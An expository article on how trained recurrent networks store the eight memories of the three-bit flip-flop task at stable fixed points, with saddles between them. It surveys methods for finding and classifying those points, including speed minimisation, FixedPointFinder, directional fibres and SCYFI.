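# The fixed-point solution of the three-bit flip-flop task in trained recurrent networks

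## The task and the idea of a network as a dynamical system

The three-bit flip-flop task is a small memory problem for recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose next internal state depends on both their current state and their current input. The network receives brief pulses of +1 or −1 on three input channels. Each of its three outputs must show the sign of the last pulse on its own channel until another pulse arrives there. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a network of 1,000 units on the task and found that it stored each of the eight possible memories at its own stable fixed point, a state that does not change and to which nearby states return. Saddles, which are unstable fixed points, lay between the memories.

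Neuroscientists use trained RNNs as models of brain circuits, but training a network does not explain how it works. The flip-flop task is simple enough to allow a fairly complete explanation, and researchers still use it to test new methods. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), for example, uses two-bit and three-bit versions to test a way of simplifying trained networks.

### The task

The name comes from electronics, where a flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. In *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (Jarne, 2024), a "set" command puts the flip-flop's output at 1, a "reset" command puts it at −1, and without a command the output stays as it is. In the network version, a single channel carries both commands, +1 for set and −1 for reset. The three-bit task uses three such flip-flops side by side.

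Each channel is at zero most of the time and carries a pulse at random moments. Each output must take the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two channels. Three bits with two values each make 2³ = 8 memory states, from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, +1, +1). From any of these, a pulse can flip any one of the three bits, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 one-bit transitions. The memory states can be pictured as the corners of a cube, and the network must be able to move along each of the cube's 12 edges in both directions.

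A pulse can also repeat the value a channel already stores, in which case nothing should change. The following sequence starts from (−1, −1, −1) and contains both kinds of pulse.

| Moment | Input | Correct outputs afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 on channel 1 | (+1, −1, −1) | bit 1 flips |
| 2 | no pulse | (+1, −1, −1) | all bits hold |
| 3 | −1 on channel 3 | (+1, −1, −1) | none: bit 3 was already −1 |
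| 4 | +1 on channel 2 | (+1, +1, −1) | bit 2 flips |
| 5 | +1 on channel 2 | (+1, +1, −1) | none: bit 2 was already +1 |
| 6 | −1 on channel 2 | (+1, −1, −1) | bit 2 flips back |

Studies differ in the frequency, duration and size of their pulses, but all use the same rule, which extends to any number of channels.

Moment 2 shows why the task needs memory. The input is zero on every channel, as it is between any two pulses, yet the correct output can be any of eight triples. The present input doesn't determine which one is correct, so the network must store that information in its own state. A fixed window of past inputs would not be enough, because the gap since the last pulse can be longer than any such window.

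Moments 4 to 6 show why the network's response must be nonlinear. The effect of a pulse has to depend on what the network is already storing, but in a linear network, whatever its weights, a given pulse shifts the output by the same amount in every state. The pulse at moment 4 has to raise output 2 from −1 to +1, a shift of 2. The identical pulse at moment 5 would then raise the output to 3, when the task requires it to stay at +1. Reading only the sign of the output would not solve the problem, because the pulse at moment 6 would lower the output from 3 to +1, when the correct answer is −1.

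### The network as a moving point

Sussillo and Barak write their network in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + J tanh(x) + B u

Here x is the hidden state, a list of the activities of all N units at one moment. The matrix J holds the weights of the connections between units, and B holds the weights from the three inputs, u, to the units. The function tanh squashes each entry of x into the range between −1 and +1 and is the only nonlinear element in the equation. The term −x is a leak that makes each activity decay to zero without input from other units or from outside. The readout, z = W tanh(x), gives the three outputs as weighted sums of the squashed activities. In the 2013 flip-flop network, the outputs also fed back into the units. Because the outputs are weighted sums of tanh(x), this feedback is equivalent to a change in J, and the equation keeps its form.

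Much later work uses discrete time instead. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define an RNN by the general rule

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where h is the hidden state, t counts time steps and F is some nonlinear function. The definition covers elaborate architectures as well as simple ones. The simplest common choice appears in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), whose three-bit network has 64 units and follows hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V uₜ + b), with recurrent weights W, input weights V and a constant offset b.

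The two forms are closely related. Jarne starts from the continuous rule dh/dt = −h + tanh(W h + V u), which differs from Sussillo and Barak's rule only in where the tanh is applied, and advances it in steps of length one. Each step adds −h + tanh(W h + V u) to the current h, so the old h cancels, leaving the discrete rule.

The hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so the 2013 network's space has 1,000 dimensions. While the input is constant, the update rule assigns each location in this space a fixed arrow that gives the direction and speed of a point there. Treating the network as a dynamical system means viewing its activity over time as the path of a single point that follows these arrows. An input pulse briefly changes all the arrows and moves the point to a new location. When the pulse ends, the earlier arrows return and the point follows them from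 there. The input between pulses is always zero, so the arrows are the same each time, and what the network remembers depends on where they lead.

### Fixed points, saddles and basins

A fixed point is a hidden state that does not change while the input is constant. In continuous time this means dx/dt = 0, and in discrete time h = F(h, u). In the flip-flop literature, the constant input of interest is zero, because the network spends most of its time without a pulse. A slow point is a hidden state that changes so slowly that the change hardly matters on the time scale of the task.

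Sussillo and Barak illustrate fixed points with a system of two variables, small enough to work out by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at a fixed point. The first is zero only where x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1, and the second only where x₂ = x₁/2. Only (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2) satisfy both conditions.

Very close to a fixed point, the curvature of the update rule is negligible, so the Jacobian, the matrix of the rule's first derivatives, determines how a small displacement grows or shrinks. A displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian keeps its direction. In continuous time it changes as e^(λt), where λ is the matching eigenvalue, so it dies away if the real part of λ is negative. A fixed point is stable if this holds for every eigenvalue. The test works the same way for 1,000 variables as for two. The two-variable case is standard textbook material,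 and UCSD's lecture slides *Nonlinear Dynamics of Neural Firing* apply it to model neurons.

For the example, the Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (1/2, −1). At (1, 1/2) and at (−1, −1/2) both eigenvalues equal −1, so these two points are stable fixed points, also called point attractors. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, about −1.37 and +0.37. The origin therefore attracts along one direction and repels along another, and such a fixed point is called a saddle. Each independent direction along which a fixed point repels counts as one unstable dimension, so the origin has one.

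Two curves run through the saddle at the origin. The stable manifold is the set of all states that flow into the saddle, and close to the saddle it follows the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue. The unstable manifold is the set of states the system reaches by flowing away from the saddle. Its two branches leave in opposite directions, and one ends at each of the two attractors.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states that end at it. In the strip where x₁ lies between −1 and 1, the stable manifold is the border between the two basins. A state slightly to either side of this border drifts towards the saddle, slows down, and then leaves for the attractor on its side, (1, 1/2) or (−1, −1/2). The system can therefore store one bit as the basin its state is in, and an input that pushes the state over the border changes the bit. *Learning reveals invisible structure in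 low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes the one-bit flip-flop as a task that calls for stable fixed points with a nonlinear boundary between them.

The same picture holds in N dimensions, but only a surface of N − 1 dimensions can separate two basins. A saddle with one unstable dimension has a stable manifold of N − 1 dimensions, so that manifold can be the boundary between two basins. A saddle with more unstable dimensions has a stable manifold of fewer dimensions, which can lie inside such a boundary or along an edge where several boundaries meet. Sussillo and Barak therefore pay particular attention to saddles with few unstable dimensions. States from a large region approach such a saddle and then move on to one of two attractors.

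In discrete time, each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. The continuous and discrete tests can give different results for the same weights and offset. If μ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the discrete rule hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + b), the corresponding eigenvalue for Jarne's continuous rule is μ − 1. A value of μ = −1.5 then gives a stable direction in continuous time, since −2.5 is below 0, but an unstable one in discrete time, where each step overshoots the fixed point by more than the last. When an eigenvalue has real part 0 in continuous time or magnitude 1 in discrete time, the fixed point is marginally stable along that direction, and the Jacobian does not determine what happens to small displacements.

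### Storing a bit before 2013

That an attractor can hold a bit was well known by the time Sussillo and Barak took up the question. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, called the long-term storage of definite bits in a network's state "information latching", and their example was a single unit with a connection to itself:

aₜ = w tanh(aₜ₋₁) + uₜ

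If the weight w is below 1, the activity a decays to zero and the unit retains no memory. If w is above 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear, one positive and one negative, so the sign of the activity stores a bit.

With w = 2 the stable points lie at about ±1.92. Suppose the unit rests at −1.92 and a pulse adds 3 for one step. The activity jumps past zero to 1.08, then climbs through 1.59 and 1.84 to settle at +1.92. A second identical pulse pushes it to 4.92, but tanh is nearly flat there, so the activity falls back to 2.00, then 1.93, then 1.92. The second pulse has no lasting effect, a behaviour that a linear network could not produce.

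Weak inputs have no lasting effect. Bengio and colleagues showed that an input below a certain threshold cannot change the stored sign, however long it lasts. For w = 2 the threshold is about 0.53, and it rises with w. They attributed this robustness essentially to the nonlinearity.

In a related 1993 paper, *Credit Assignment through Time*, Bengio and Frasconi described the general principle that a network holds a bit by keeping its state inside the basin of an attractor, and an input erases the bit by pushing the state out. Both papers were mainly about a drawback of storing bits this way. Near a stable fixed point, every step shrinks small differences, including those that gradient-based training uses to link a late error to an early cause. In the example with w = 2, a displacement near a stable point shrinks to about 0.17 of its size per step, and to less than a ten-millionth after ten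 steps. When Bengio and colleagues trained the single unit to latch one bit and hold it through noise, training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. A network that stores bits reliably may therefore be hard to find by gradient descent, even though one can write it down in a line.

In *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, Sussillo and Abbott (2009) used a different training method, FORCE learning. It changes the weights fast enough to keep the output error small from the start, and the rest of training finds weights that no longer need correction. One of their demonstrations was a four-bit memory, the direct forerunner of the three-bit task. The network had 1,200 units, four outputs and eight inputs. Each output had one input that switched it to +1 and another that switched it to −1. The inputs connected to the units at random, so the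 four bits had no separate channels inside the network. After training, each output still followed its own inputs with little crosstalk.

Sussillo and Abbott wrote that this performance required 16 fixed-point attractors, one for each combination of outputs. They inferred this number from the task's requirements and did not locate the points in the trained network. They also warned that it would be extremely difficult to understand such a network by studying its connections, since most of these started out random and had no obvious relation to the task.

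In older models of memory, such as those of John Hopfield in the 1980s, the designer chose the mechanism and built the attractors in. Sussillo and Barak asked what mechanism a network arrives at when training prescribes only its outputs at each moment. Training did not guarantee eight stable fixed points, the obvious guess for the three-bit task, because the network has to hold its outputs only for the length of the gaps between pulses. Sussillo and Barak pointed out that a slow point may be adequate for that. The route from one memory to the next was even less certain, because the training targets specify the outputs before and after a transition but not the path through the other 997 dimensions.

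## How the fixed points of a trained network are found and classified

To learn what mechanism training had produced, Sussillo and Barak had to find the fixed points of a network with 1,000 units. Solving dx/dt = 0 by hand is impractical for a network that large, so they turned the problem into a minimisation. Researchers still use their method or close variants of it.

### Why running the network misses the saddles

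Stable fixed points are easy to find by running the network with zero input until it settles. This method does not find saddles, because to reach one the state would have to start exactly on the saddle's stable manifold, which has no volume. In the two-variable example above, an offset of one billionth along the unstable direction of the saddle at (0, 0) grows as e^(0.37t). It reaches 0.1 after about 50 time units, and the state then moves to one of the attractors.

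Running the equations backwards reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, which turns a repeller (a fixed point that is unstable in every direction) into an attractor. But the saddle's eigenvalues change from 0.37 and −1.37 to −0.37 and 1.37, so it is still a saddle and a simulation still won't converge to it.

### Minimising the speed

Sussillo and Barak write the network's equation under constant input as dx/dt = F(x) and define

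q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

F(x) is the velocity of the state, so q = ½|F(x)|² is the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is never negative and is zero only at a fixed point. For a small displacement δ from a fixed point, F is approximately F′δ, where F′ is the Jacobian, and q is approximately ½|F′δ|². Since q increases along both attracting and repelling directions, saddles are local minima of q, just as attractors are, and a routine that minimizes q can find them.

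The gradient of q gives the downhill direction:

∇q(x) = F′(x)ᵀ F(x)

For the 2013 network, the entry of F′ in row i and column j is Jᵢⱼ(1 − tanh²(xⱼ)), with a further −1 on the diagonal. The search converges faster if it also uses the second derivatives of q. The matrix of these derivatives is F′ᵀF′ plus the sum over k of Fₖ times the matrix of second derivatives of Fₖ. Sussillo and Barak kept only F′ᵀF′, which is the Gauss–Newton approximation. It is simpler to compute and loses little accuracy near a fixed point, because every omitted term is multiplied by an Fₖ, which approaches zero there.

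The two-variable example shows the difference between running the system and minimising q. From the state (0.2, 0.1), the system itself moves away from the saddle and ends at (1, 1/2). At that state F = (0.096, 0), and the Jacobian has the rows (−0.04, 0.96) and (0.5, −1). A full Gauss–Newton step solves F′ᵀF′δ = −∇q for the displacement δ, which here is about (−0.218, −0.109). Repeated steps lead to the saddle:

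| Step | x₁ | x₂ | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | −0.018 | −0.009 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | −3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |

For the flip-flop network, Sussillo and Barak proceeded as follows:

1. They drove the network through all the transitions between memory states and picked 600 of the visited states at random.
2. With the input at zero, they minimised q from each of these starting states, with a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰.
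3. They accepted an end point as a fixed point if its q was of the same order as the tolerance.
4. They merged end points that coincided, which left 26 distinct fixed points.
5. They computed the Jacobian at each one and found its eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues with a positive real part is the number of unstable dimensions.

Starting from visited states directs the search to the part of the space the network uses. The search needs many starting points because q usually has many minima, and each run ends in only one of them.

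In discrete time, the change over one step replaces the velocity, so q = ½|h − F(h, 0)|², where F is now the update rule. An eigenvalue is then unstable if its magnitude exceeds 1. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, minimised this form of q starting from 10,000 states the network had visited.

The largest eigenvalue magnitude of the Jacobian is enough to tell whether a fixed point is stable. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) estimates it for an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, using power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian to a vector. The median was 0.15 and the maximum 0.95, so every fixed point in the analysis was stable. The fixed points of an untrained copy were also all stable, with a median of 0.05, so stability alone is not evidence that training created a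 fixed point.

To find out where the unstable directions lead, which the eigenvalues do not show, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started their networks a small distance from each fixed point and recorded where the state went. They summarised the results as a directed graph, with fixed points as nodes and edges weighted by the probability of each move. Each stable point had an edge only to itself, while each unstable point had at least two edges, which led to nearby stable points.

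### Ghosts and slow points

A minimisation of q can also end at a state that is not a fixed point. The gradient F′ᵀF is zero in three situations:

- F is zero. The state is a fixed point, and q has its lowest possible value.
- Every entry of the Jacobian is zero.
- F is not zero, but the transposed Jacobian maps it to zero. (Sussillo and Barak state this condition for the Jacobian itself, but the gradient formula requires the transpose.)

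The entries of a large Jacobian are very unlikely to all be zero at once, so Sussillo and Barak attribute most of the local minima in RNNs to a velocity that the transposed Jacobian maps to zero.

They call such a minimum a ghost, because it can mark the place where a fixed point would be if the parameters were slightly different. Their example is

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

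Fixed points require x₁ = x₂ and (x₁ − 1/2)² = −a. If a is negative, there are two, one stable and one a saddle. They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive, but q still has a local minimum, called a ghost, at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2). The velocity there is (−a/2, −a/2), and the Jacobian has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2. (The paper prints −√2 for the second, but the eigenvalue of its matrix is −2.) Nearby states on many different paths therefore move quickly towards a single line in the direction (1, 1) and then drift slowly along it.

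For small a, a state takes roughly 2π/√a time units to pass through the channel, or about 600 units for a = 0.0001. A ghost like this can serve as a memory if the task never requires the network to hold a bit for more than, say, 50 units. Noise can also make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed point.

The Jacobian is useful at a slow point only if the linear part of the motion dominates. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term F′δ to be larger than both the constant drift F and the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. At a fixed point the drift is zero, so both conditions hold for any small enough displacement δ, as long as F′δ is not zero. At a slow point the displacement must be neither too small nor too large. For the ghost with a = 0.3, displacements of about 0.11 to 4 along the attracting direction (1, −1) satisfy both conditions.

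Sussillo and Barak tested the usefulness of slow points on a different task, in which a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses. An ideal network would store the two continuous values on a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, on which states drifted very little during a trial of about 30 seconds. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the linearisation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points. For pulses between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot. At two points on the sheet, q was around 10⁻²¹. Sussillo and Barak could not rule out that these were ghosts, but noted that the distinction made no practical difference.

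### FixedPointFinder

Deriving the Jacobian by hand for each new architecture is laborious. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) is a toolbox that computes the derivatives by automatic differentiation. It works with any differentiable function that takes an input and a state and returns the next state. The user supplies the starting states and a constant input, and the toolbox returns the fixed points it finds and their Jacobians. It was written for TensorFlow and later gained a PyTorch version.

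The FixedPointFinder demonstration uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 16 units to perform the three-bit flip-flop task. An LSTM uses gates to control what it keeps. Each unit has a hidden value and a cell value, so the toolbox searches in 32 dimensions. According to the user guide, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* entry, the toolbox found eight stable fixed points, one for each memory state, and a number of saddles between them.

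In the source code of rnntoolkit, a PyTorch port with the same option names, the search minimises q from all the starting states together. It stops when, for every state, either q is below 10⁻¹² or the change in q from one step to the next is below 10⁻²⁰ times the learning rate, or after 5,000 steps at most. It then merges results that agree to within 10⁻³. The limit of 10⁻¹² is close to the best that the default 32-bit numbers allow, since rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷ per unit give a q of around 10⁻¹³ in a network with 16 units.

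A minimisation can converge to a fixed point in a region the network never visits, so by default the port discards points whose normalised distance from the starting states exceeds 10. The port can also run further minimisation on points whose q is more than ten times the median, but this option is off by default.

A search stuck at a ghost also meets the stopping rule, because q stops changing there even if it is still large. The port does not remove such points, so the user has to check the final values of q. The Python library canns has its own version of the tool, with the same default tolerances and an added final threshold of 10⁻⁸. It draws 1,024 starting states by default and, among duplicates, keeps the one with the lowest q.

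### What the search can miss

This procedure is not guaranteed to find every fixed point. The result depends first of all on the starting states. In the two-variable example, the gradient of q is also zero at about (0.64, 0.23), where q is about 0.013. This point is a pass between two valleys rather than a minimum. One valley leads down to the saddle at (0, 0) and the other to the attractor at (1, 1/2). A mirror-image pass lies at (−0.64, −0.23). If every start lay on the attractor side of one of these passes, a descent in small steps would find both attractors but miss the saddle. The same can happen in a trained network, because it spends most of its time near its attractors.

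Recent studies differ widely in how much of the state space they search. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies networks that switch between two rhythms. It runs six searches per rhythm, one from the network's average state in that rhythm and five from slightly perturbed copies of that state. This is enough to find a fixed point at the centre of a rhythm, but it would be a poor way to survey the saddles of a flip-flop network.

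The threshold on q also affects which points are counted as fixed. The same study accepts points below 10⁻¹⁰, with q defined without the factor ½, while *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which analyses sentence classifiers, accepts approximate fixed points below 10⁻⁸. The ghost with a = 0.0001 has a q of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so it would pass the looser threshold and fail the stricter one. A count of fixed points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. A topological rule about the numbers of different types of fixed point can reveal that some are missing, but not where they are.

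### Directional fibres

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, replaced the many separate searches with a walk along a curve. Their network changes by f(v) = tanh(Wv) − v at each step. For a fixed direction c, they define the directional fibre as the set of states at which f(v) is parallel to c:

f(v) = αc

This gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the N entries of v, and α), so the solutions normally form a curve. Every fixed point lies on this curve for any c, because a point where f(v) = 0 satisfies the equation with α = 0. Following the curve and recording the points where α = 0 therefore finds fixed points of every type, including saddles.

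The algorithm follows the curve by computing the tangent at the current point, taking a step in that direction, and using Newton's method to return to the curve. Katz and Reggia proved that, if W is invertible and the curve has a well-defined tangent at the current point, one can compute a step length that rules out a jump to another part of the curve. The algorithm also checks each new tangent against the last one, so it never turns back.

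A walk can miss fixed points because the curve may consist of separate pieces, as the two-variable example shows. With c = (1, 0), the second rate must be zero, so the fibre is the straight line x₂ = x₁/2. Along it α = x₁(1 − x₁²)/2, which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so a single walk passes through all three fixed points. With c = (−0.1, 1), the fibre is x₂ = −0.05x₁/(0.9 − x₁²), which breaks into three pieces with one fixed point on each. A walk that starts at the origin reaches only the saddle.

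Katz and Reggia compared their fibre method with an existing solver that searches locally for fixed points and slow points. On one 64-unit network, the fibre method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the fibre method missed. Neither list was complete, so the two methods are better used together. They also replaced the arbitrary threshold with a bound on rounding error, rejecting a point only if f(v) was too large for rounding to explain. At most 86 of the solver's rejected points on this network were close enough to the bound to be doubtful, too few to explain why the fibre method found 218 more fixed points.

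### Exact search in ReLU networks

If the units use the rectified linear function (ReLU), max(0, z), in place of tanh, the fixed points can be computed exactly. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of the form

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + h

where A is diagonal and h is a constant offset. Each unit is either on (z above 0) or off, and for any given pattern of on and off units the rule is linear. A network with M units thus has 2ᴹ regions, and ordinary linear algebra gives one candidate fixed point in nearly every region. The candidate is real if its own signs match the pattern that produced it. If they do not match, it lies outside its region, and Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual.

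For example, a single unit might follow the rule 0.5z + max(0, z) − 1. With the unit on, the rule is 1.5z − 1 and the candidate is z = 2. With the unit off, the rule is 0.5z − 1 and the candidate is z = −2. Each candidate's sign matches the assumed state of the unit, so both are fixed points. The slopes of 1.5 and 0.5 show that the first is unstable and the second stable.

Checking every region is impossible for large networks, since 64 units give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ regions. SCYFI, the algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues, starts from a random pattern of signs and solves for the candidate fixed point. If the candidate is virtual, SCYFI uses the candidate's signs as the next pattern and solves again, with a fresh random start after a set number of failures. It also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a sequence of k states, by solving for k regions at once. The points it returns are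 exact up to rounding, so it needs no threshold on q and cannot return a ghost as a fixed point.

SCYFI finds every fixed point if it has enough random starts, but there is no general way to know how many are enough. In tests on larger systems with one known fixed point, the number of regions it had to search generally grew polynomially with the number of units, or more slowly. Eisenmann and colleagues proved that the search takes at most linear time under conditions that include ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1. But that condition makes every step bring any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point. The proof therefore does not cover a flip-flop network that stores eight memories at eight stable fixed points. SCYFI also does not apply directly to tanh networks or LSTMs, including the 2013 and 2018 networks.

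Finding every fixed point can be guaranteed for networks whose weight matrix has low rank. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, showed that if the matrix has rank R, the dynamics can be described in R dimensions. Each of the N ReLU units divides this R-dimensional space along a flat boundary, and the number of resulting regions grows only as Nᴿ. For 64 units and rank 3 there are at most 43,745 regions, few enough to check them all. Pals and colleagues also tested SCYFI on a network with 17 fixed points, and it generally missed some of them when allowed as many matrix inversions as their own method needed. They add that SCYFI can be faster in some cases, and that an exhaustive check may still take too much computation when the rank is moderate.

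### From saddles to basin boundaries

Because a list of saddles does not show where the basins of attraction meet, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, construct the stable and unstable manifolds of the saddles that SCYFI finds. Within the saddle's region, the eigenvectors of the Jacobian give each manifold exactly. The algorithm then samples points on the manifold, runs them forwards for the unstable manifold or backwards for the stable one, and fits a new flat or curved piece in each region they enter. Running the network backwards requires an invertible update rule. If SCYFI misses a saddle, the computed boundaries will have a gap.

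In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) look for the boundaries between basins directly. They train a deep network to approximate a function of the state that grows exponentially along the system's trajectories and is zero exactly on these boundaries. Minimising the size of this function leads to boundary states, much as minimising q leads to fixed points. They apply the method to trained RNNs and other systems, and use it to design perturbations that push a state from one basin into another.

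## The memory states and saddles found in the 2013 network

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network had 1,000 randomly connected tanh units, and FORCE training changed only its 3,000 output weights. Because the outputs fed back into the units, changing these weights was enough to create new fixed points.

### The 26 fixed points

The search from 600 visited states, with all inputs at zero, ended at 26 distinct fixed points of three types:

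| Number | Unstable dimensions | Where nearby states go |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | back to the fixed point, which holds one of the eight memories |
| 16 | 1 | to one of two memory states |
| 2 | 4 | apparently to one of three memory states |

The paper does not print the figure of 16, which is what remains after subtracting the other two groups from 26.

The network stored its memories at eight stable points rather than relying on slow points. Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for the two points with four unstable dimensions.

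The list of 26 fixed points cannot be complete, because the network's equation implies an odd number of them. The equation has no constant offsets and tanh is an odd function, so reversing the sign of every activity reverses every rate of change. Fixed points therefore come in pairs, x and −x, except for the origin, which is a fixed point without a partner.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a standard result in topology, implies a larger shortfall. Because the leak term pulls the state of such a network inwards from far away, fixed points with an even number of unstable dimensions must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, provided none is marginally stable. The list has 10 of the even kind and 16 of the odd kind, so the search missed at least seven of the even kind. It may have missed them because all its starting states came from the routes the network takes between memories.

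### Saddles between the memories

Sussillo and Barak plotted the fixed points in the first three principal components, the three directions along which the network's activity varied most. There, the memory states are arranged like the corners of a cube, and the 24 one-bit transitions run between neighbouring corners.

To find out which memories a saddle connects, Sussillo and Barak started the network just off the saddle, on either side along its unstable dimension, and let it run without input. The two paths ended at different memory states. These runs took place in all 1,000 dimensions, so their end points do not depend on the plot. The cube shape does depend on the plot, which shows only three dimensions, and points that look close together in it may be far apart in the other 997.

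The plot also leaves out much of a pulse's effect, because pulses move the state mainly in dimensions it doesn't show. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, found the same in two-bit networks of 500 units. The fixed points lay in a plane and the state was close to that plane most of the time, so the activity looked two-dimensional in a principal component analysis. But the pulses switched the memory by driving the state out of the plane. Ceni and colleagues warn against choosing dimensions only by the variance they explain.

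The network had 16 saddles and a cube has 12 edges, so if every edge has at least one saddle, four are extra. Sussillo and Barak point out that there can be more than one saddle between two attractors. The boundary between two basins is a surface of 999 dimensions and can contain several saddles, just as a ridge between two valleys can have two passes. Because the equation is symmetric, a second saddle on one edge has a counterpart on the opposite edge of the cube. Sussillo and Barak call the extra saddles "redundant" and note that they do not appear in networks designed to store eight patterns, such as those of Hopfield and Tank.

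These numbers come from a single trained network, and another network might well have a different set of saddles. *From Redundancy to Minimality* provides some evidence for this. It compares the fixed points of trained piecewise-linear networks with a regular grid that has memories at the corners and saddles between them. Three-bit networks with six ReLU units had all eight memories in the expected places but only about 41% of the saddles, and the larger networks they were derived from had about 28% of the saddles. These percentages cover only the reduced networks that reached the simplest form and their parents. A saddle counted only if it had the right type and lay near its expected position, so some of the missing saddles may have moved. The memories were still much more consistent than the saddles.

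### The pulse-amplitude experiment

Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network uses a saddle between two memories to switch from one to the other, since the saddle's location alone does not prove this. They chose the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), which a pulse of +1 on channel 1 normally causes. They repeated the pulse, raising its amplitude from 0 to 1 in small steps, and followed the network's state each time. For the plot, they combined the third principal component with the input direction to show both the displacement and the switch.

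During the pulse, the input drove the state away from the first memory. The state then relaxed under the network's own dynamics. As the pulse amplitude rose, the path came closer to the saddle, until the state went on to the second memory. Sussillo and Barak concluded that the saddle mediates this transition.

### How a saddle routes a transition

The bit can flip without the state passing through the saddle. The saddle's stable manifold forms at least part of the boundary between the two basins, and the bit flips if the state is on the other side of that boundary when the pulse ends. The state passes near the saddle only if it lands very close to the boundary.

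Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example has attractors at (−1, −1/2) and (1, 1/2) and a saddle at (0, 0). If a sudden push from the first attractor increases only x₁, it must exceed about 1.352 to switch the memory, because the saddle's stable manifold lies at x₁ ≈ 0.352 when x₂ = −1/2.

| Size of push | State after the push | Closest later approach to the saddle | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
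| 1.00 | (0.00, −0.5) | 0.38 | (−1, −1/2) |
| 1.35 | (0.35, −0.5) | below 0.01 | (−1, −1/2) |
| 1.36 | (0.36, −0.5) | 0.03 | (1, 1/2) |
| 1.80 | (0.80, −0.5) | 0.72 | (1, 1/2) |

The two pushes nearest the threshold bring the state close to the saddle, but the largest push switches the memory without bringing the state near it. A full-size pulse in the 2013 network can likewise carry the state well past the boundary. The saddle then affects the switch only through its stable manifold, which determines where the boundary lies.

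The link between saddles and boundaries rests on a theorem that engineers use to study the stability of power systems. *Spectral Koopman Method for Identifying Stability Boundary*, from 2023, lists its conditions:

- No fixed point on the boundary is marginally stable.
- Where stable and unstable manifolds meet, they cross and do not merely touch.
- Every trajectory on the boundary approaches a fixed point.

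Under these conditions, the boundary of a basin consists of the stable manifolds of the fixed points on it. *Spectral Koopman Method for Identifying Stability Boundary* (2023) gives a second theorem that if a system has two or more attractors, the boundary of each basin contains at least one saddle with exactly one unstable dimension.

The stable manifolds of saddles with one unstable dimension make up almost the whole boundary between basins of attraction, as *Calculating Domain of Attraction Boundary of Power Systems* (2026) explains. The stable manifold of a fixed point with two or more unstable dimensions has fewer dimensions than the boundary, so it covers no area of it, just as a line covers no area of a plane. In the 2013 network, the two points with four unstable dimensions have stable manifolds of 996 dimensions, while the boundary has 999. This fits Sussillo and Barak's remark that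 these points have no obvious use. The list of fixed points is incomplete, but any missing point with two or more unstable dimensions would have almost no effect on switching. A missing stable point would matter more because it would have its own basin.

Sussillo and Barak did not check whether their network meets the theorem's conditions, but simulations of another memory network agree with the theorem. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) maps the basins of an 81-unit network on a series of planes, each passing through a different saddle with one unstable dimension. Every one of these saddles lay exactly on a basin boundary.

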